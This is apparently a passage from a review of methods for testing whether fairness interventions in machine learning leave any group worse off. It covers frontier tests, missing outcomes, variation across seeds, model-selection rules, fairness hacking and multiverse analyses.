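Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker than enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The replacement algorithm chose sicker patients in both groups and removed most of the gap between them. It met all three conditions in every split. The median p-value was 0.0001 and the largest was 0.0009, both below the threshold of 0.025. Simpler prediction methods gave almost the same results.

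Auerbach and colleagues also varied the margins to test how large an improvement the data support. They could establish a 64% reduction in the gap with no loss of accuracy for either group and, separately, a 9% gain in accuracy for both groups with no increase in the gap. Both figures are well below the averages in the table because the test supports only improvements that chance is unlikely to explain. On average, the gap fell by 82%, and accuracy rose by 16% for Black patients and 43% for White patients.

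The results for Black patients limited how large a gain in accuracy the test could support, because their measured gain was smaller and they were only 11% of the patients. Roughly 730 people were enrolled in each test half, and probably only a minority of them were Black. The overall p-value was above zero to four decimal places in five splits, and in four of those it came from the condition on Black patients' accuracy.

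This is strong evidence that the hospital could have chosen patients with greater needs in both groups. It is less clear whether both groups gained, because the measure doesn't count how many people from each group are in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that predicting health needs instead of costs made the shares of Black and White patients among those selected more equal. The number of places is fixed, so if the same happened here, White patients lost places.

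That need not mean the programme served White patients worse overall. Enrolled White patients had 43% more chronic illnesses on average under the replacement, so the number enrolled would have to fall by more than 30% before their total number of chronic illnesses fell. But a White patient who lost a place might reasonably reject the claim that the group lost nothing.

The result also depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve. When the researchers measured accuracy by patients' health costs but still measured fairness by illness, they apparently could not show that an improvement was possible, though their sentence reporting this misstates the null hypothesis. The hospital's algorithm predicts costs, so it is not surprising that it is harder to beat on that measure.

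### Testing whether an algorithm is on the frontier

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, test for possible improvements without first choosing a replacement. They estimate the pairs of group errors that algorithms could achieve with the available information, then check whether the current algorithm is on the frontier of that set.

Suppose the current error rates are 20% for one group and 30% for the other. An improvement must not raise either error rate or widen the ten-point gap. Error rates of 18% and 27% would qualify, but 10% and 29% would widen the gap to 19 points.

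Picture the achievable pairs as one region on a graph and the pairs that would count as improvements as another. Both regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. If the current algorithm is on the frontier, the regions only touch, and a straight line can separate them. If it is not, they overlap, and no line can. The test statistic is

$$T = \sqrt{n}\,\inf_q \left(\hat h_C(q) + \hat h_E(-q)\right)^2,$$

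where $E$ is the estimated set of achievable pairs, $C$ is the set of improvements, and $\hat h_S(q)$ measures how far a set $S$ extends in direction $q$. If a separating line exists, the sum in brackets is zero for some direction, apart from sampling error. A large $T$ is therefore evidence that a better algorithm exists.

The result does not depend on an analyst's skill at finding a replacement, which is an advantage over the test by Auerbach and colleagues. Liu and Molinari can also estimate how far the current algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. But the 2024 version uses the same measure for accuracy and fairness, and Auerbach and colleagues point out that it can't handle constraints such as a fixed number of places. Liu and Molinari's June 2025 revision added a re-analysis of a hospital algorithm and found that both its accuracy and fairness could improve.

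An algorithm can be on this frontier even though a Pareto improvement is possible. Changing the error rates from 20% and 30% to 10% and 29% would help both groups, but the test does not count this as an improvement because the gap widens from 10 to 19 percentage points. Liang and colleagues, who defined the frontier, show that this can happen when the inputs are group-skewed. A test of only whether one group can gain without another losing should drop the condition on the gap.

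### When outcomes are missing for some people

All these tests assume that researchers know the true outcome for everyone in the data. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the bank refuses many people from one group who would have repaid, its records will not show those mistakes, and its algorithm will look more accurate for that group than it is.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the frontier test to data with missing outcomes. They also allow different measures for accuracy and fairness. One of their methods needs no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It applies when outcomes are yes-or-no, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and fairness is the gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions.

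The method treats the current algorithm as right about every person whose outcome is missing. This is the worst case for the replacement, because it is counted as wrong whenever the two algorithms disagree about one of these people. When they agree, the missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison. If the replacement still makes fewer mistakes for both groups, it is better for both whatever the missing outcomes are.

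Suppose a group has 1,000 loan applicants, and the bank knows the outcomes for 600 of them. On those 600, a new algorithm makes 50 fewer mistakes than the current one. Among the other 400, the two algorithms disagree about 30 people. Even if the current algorithm is right about all 30, the new one makes 20 fewer mistakes in total, which raises accuracy for the group by two percentage points. If they disagree about 70 people instead, accuracy could fall by as much as two points, and the bank can't tell from the data whether the group would gain or lose.

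Liu and colleagues prove that if the current algorithm is off the frontier under this assumption, a single replacement improves accuracy for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap in positive decisions. They also show how to construct the replacement that maximizes the guaranteed gain for the group that gains less. The proof requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant, so it does not cover a bank that never lends to people with certain features.

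Their second method gives more precise answers but needs a stronger assumption, that recorded facts fully explain whose outcomes are missing. Researchers can then give more weight to people who resemble those with missing outcomes. For example, a borrower who had a 25% chance of getting a loan would count four times. The method fails if loan officers also relied on something not in the records, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. The October 2026 draft is preliminary, and Liu and colleagues are still developing the software and the first applications to real data.

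## How seeds and analysis choices change the verdict

The tests in the last section compare finished models. But training involves chance, so training the same system twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Some of this randomness comes from the seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers also make choices, such as which model to keep and which metric to report. Either the randomness or these choices can make a group's loss look like a gain.

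### The same method, run again

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran fairness methods and ordinary classifiers on ten random splits of each of five datasets, training on two thirds of the people and testing on the rest. Fairness scores varied a lot between splits. The smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters, so each of its test sets had only about 39 people. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results for several splits.

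Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, studied 27 image classifiers, 22 of which used fairness methods. They trained each one 16 times with the same split, seed, starting weights and data order. The 16 models still differed, because parallel computation can round numbers slightly differently each time. For one method, tested on photographs of faces, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. Another method scored 17.9% on a measure of unequal treatment in one run and 20.4% in the next, on either side of the 20% limit used in a US legal case.

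A lucky run can also reverse the verdict on a method. One fairness method had an average bias score of 8.7%, worse than the baseline's 7.4%. But the method scored 6.1% in one run and the baseline scored 7.8% in another, so a researcher who ran each once could have concluded that the method helped. This kind of reversal was possible in 14 of 154 comparisons. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 fairness papers from 2016 to 2020, and only 11 used more than one training run.

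Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that data order caused most of the variation in fairness scores in their experiments. They trained a small neural network on census incomes 50 times with the same data order but different starting weights, and 50 times with the same starting weights but different data orders. Fairness scores rose and fell together during training when runs shared a data order, with an average correlation of 0.94. When runs shared only the starting weights, the correlation was 0.04. The last examples used in training have the most influence on the model. When the researchers rearranged the data for one final pass so that the last batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, the fairness gap fell about as much as with established fairness methods.

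Results can also be stable. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) reports standard deviations of only 0.004 to 0.006 over five seeds for accuracy and two fairness measures. Because variation differs between systems, researchers need to measure it in their own.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six language models repeatedly without retraining them and found that their patterns of bias changed from run to run. Averaging over more runs or splits reduces this kind of noise, but it cannot remove a bias that every test set shares. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) warns that a randomly chosen test set tends to repeat the biases of the training set. It proposes choosing test cases by propensity score matching, which compares members of different groups who are otherwise similar.

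### Predictions that depend on the draw

A group's results can look steady while predictions for its members change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of the same training data, and repeated this for ten splits. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree:

$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

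Here $B$ is the number of models, of which $B_0$ predict "no" and $B_1$ predict "yes". With 100 models, a 90–10 split gives a self-consistency of 0.82, and an even split gives about 0.5. On a well-known set of criminal records, almost a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, meaning that about half the models predicted they would reoffend and half predicted they would not.

Cooper and colleagues found that most of the fairness gaps on standard datasets were small when averaged over many models. With logistic regression on the criminal records, the gap in false-positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Researchers who report only one model could easily find no gap or one twice as large. But a court or a bank uses one model, and that model's gap affects the people being judged.

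Their remedy is to combine the models' predictions by vote and to give no prediction when too few agree. On census income data, this lowered the false-negative rate from 5.3% to 3.5% for women and from 11.6% to 7.6% for men. The new rates leave out everyone for whom the system gave no prediction. The models' error rate for those people would have been close to 40%, compared with 17% for single models overall. Whether the change is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on how someone else decides those cases.

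### Why small groups move most

If a new seed changes one prediction from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 2 points in a group with 50 test cases and by 0.02 points in a group with 5,000. A larger test set solves this problem, but small groups also tend to have few training examples, which makes the model's predictions for them less certain and more likely to change with small changes in training. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, high-earning women were the smallest of four subgroups, and the share whose prediction changed at least once in late training was almost twice as high as in any other subgroup.

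Small groups therefore need more training runs. Suppose a group's accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, on a fixed test set, and the new method is exactly as good as the old one. To rule out a loss of $\varepsilon$, researchers need to run each method about

$$k = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times. With a two-point margin, 80% power and a 5% chance of a false pass, that is 28 runs if $\sigma$ is 3 points, but a single run if $\sigma$ is 0.5. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a study of face detection, trains its model three times and reports the means. With three runs of each method and $\sigma = 3$, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of 2.4 points.

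Ganesh and colleagues found a way to measure the variation with less compute. Saved versions from late in a single training run had almost the same spread of fairness scores as 200 separate runs. This may not work for large language models, which usually train on most of their data only once.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a new method has no effect. Across runs, accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points for the minority and 0.5 points for the majority. The researchers train ten models, keep the one with the best minority accuracy, and compare it with the baseline's average. The best of ten results is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the minority seems to gain about 4.6 points. If the two groups' results vary independently, the majority's expected change is zero.

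Even if every gain for the minority meant a loss for the majority, the majority's accuracy would fall only slightly. If the minority were 10% of the test cases and overall accuracy stayed the same, a 4.6-point gain for the minority would lower the majority's accuracy by only 0.5 points. Picking the luckiest run for a small group therefore tends to produce the result authors most like to report, a large gain for the minority and almost no change for the majority.

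Giving the baseline the same number of runs helps, but it doesn't always make the comparison fair. If two methods are equally good on average, the one with more variable scores will usually have the better best run. In a poster about the experiments with identical training runs, Qian (2022) reports that fairness methods made fairness scores more variable in 53 of the 154 comparisons.

A model that does well because of a lucky seed may still be worth using. If researchers choose it by its test results, part of its advantage is luck in the test sample and will disappear when the model is tested on new people. The rest is a real improvement for the minority. Researchers therefore need fresh test data to show that one model is better, and an average over many training runs to show that a method is.

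### Rules for picking the final model

Most fairness methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so each method produces many models and researchers have to pick one. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, tested how much the rule for picking matters. They compared four methods for predicting people's professions from short biographies. The groups combined gender with economic status, and fairness depended on how much the groups' true-positive rates differed. Each model's score was its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness:

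$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2 + (1-\text{fairness})^2}.$$

They used one set of data to pick each model and another to measure its distance. The table shows four of their seven rules. Distances are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Rule for picking a model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
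| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, at most 10 points less accurate | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method is best under exactly one rule. A-ADV is best under the first rule and worst under the second and fourth, so both its inventors and its critics could choose a rule that supports their view.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose comparing methods by the area under the whole curve of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. On this measure, DADV scores slightly higher than A-ADV, 44.5 to 44.0. This avoids picking a point on the curve arbitrarily, but a developer can use only one point, and the accuracy and fairness measures used here don't show which group lost. For a claim about groups, researchers should fix the rule for choosing a point before testing any method.

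### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, define fairness hacking as choosing an analysis because it makes an algorithm look fair or unfair. In the intra-metric kind, someone keeps the same metric and adds or drops attributes, such as age or race, until the result is convenient. In the inter-metric kind, someone keeps the same attribute and tries different metrics. Meding and Hagendorff describe a deliberate practice, but a researcher who tries several reasonable analyses and reports the most impressive one can mislead readers without meaning to.

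A simple model that predicted people's use of health care from a US survey was biased against white people by four of 12 metrics and against Black people by the other eight. An engineer could support either conclusion by choosing which single metric to report.

The number of attributes tested mattered too. The gap in true-positive rates by race was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The usual correction for testing all 134 of the survey's yes-or-no attributes widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the same gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction protects against finding bias by chance, but a company that wants to find no bias could exploit it by testing many irrelevant attributes.

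This trick doesn't work with non-inferiority tests, since every group has to pass, but a company could still drop or merge groups.

The way researchers combine scores across tasks can also make results easier to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The median was 13 tasks when the ranking used average scores and 22 when it used average win rates. The study ranked models, not groups, but a group's average score can also rise because of large gains on a few tasks.

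### Rerunning a study under every reasonable choice

A multiverse analysis reruns a study under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to models that predict who has public health insurance in the US. They varied nine design decisions, including the type of model, how to group ages, and the cut-off for a positive prediction, which gave 61,440 combinations. Their fairness measure was the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. Across the combinations, it ranged from 0, the fairest possible score, to 1, the least fair.

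They then tested every model in 28 ways, varying how they grouped people by race, whether they left out some racial groups, and which part of the population they used. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main test and 0, a perfect score, in another.

Careful evaluators would probably disagree much less than this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the measure can reach 1 if a model is wrong about a handful of people. Some of the tests also left out minorities, a practice that Simson and colleagues call "highly questionable". Their study shows how far a dishonest evaluator could shift the result, but it doesn't measure how uncertain an honest result is.

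The method also works for studies that rely on language models. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran published analyses of texts and found that switching language models could change the estimates. One of the models failed completely in 36 cases. Researchers who use LLM judges should report such failures too.

### A grid for claims about groups

The same idea can test a claim that no group lost:

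1. Before seeing any results, name the groups, the non-inferiority margin for each, and the group that should gain.
2. List the judges, metrics, groupings and baselines that a careful critic could defend, with a reason for each. Include a well-tuned baseline and at least two unrelated judges.
3. Choose one combination as the main analysis, and fix the rule for picking models.
4. List the seeds, and train both the new method and the baselines with every seed.
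5. Run every combination, and test every group in each cell of the resulting grid.
6. Report the share of cells in which every group passes, and say which group fails in each of the others. Report separately whether the group that should gain did so.

Seeds differ from the other items because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. It therefore makes sense to average over them in each cell and use confidence intervals that allow for the variation between them. Researchers should also publish the results for each seed, so that readers can see how bad an unlucky run might be.

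Suppose a company retrains its chatbot and claims that no group lost. It measures the share of answers that a judge finds acceptable and sets a margin of two points. The grid has two baselines, two groupings and two judges. Each figure is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in the group with the weakest result, so a cell passes if the figure is above −2. (All the figures are invented.)

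| Baseline | Grouping | LLM judge | Members of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot | Age | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Current chatbot | Age and region | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| Well-tuned standard training | Age | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Well-tuned standard training | Age and region | −1.8 | −3.8 |

Every group passes in six of the eight cells. Both failures occur when members of the groups judge the answers and the company divides people by age and region. Suppose older people in the north are the group that fails both times, with full intervals of −3.1 to +2.3 and −3.8 to +1.6. The company has too few of their judgements to tell whether they lost anything, so it should collect more next.

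Some cells are more credible than others, so the 75% is not the probability that the claim is true. The two failures deserve more weight than the six passes because they come from the judges who know best what the groups want and from the grouping most likely to reveal a hidden loss. The cells are also not independent. If the company added two LLM judges that made the same mistakes as the first, 14 of 16 cells would pass, and the share would rise to 88% without any new evidence about older people in the north.

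A large grid can also take a lot of compute to run. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their combinations was enough to identify the decisions that mattered most. Such a sample could easily miss a rare combination in which one group loses, so researchers should run all of the most credible combinations and sample only from the rest.
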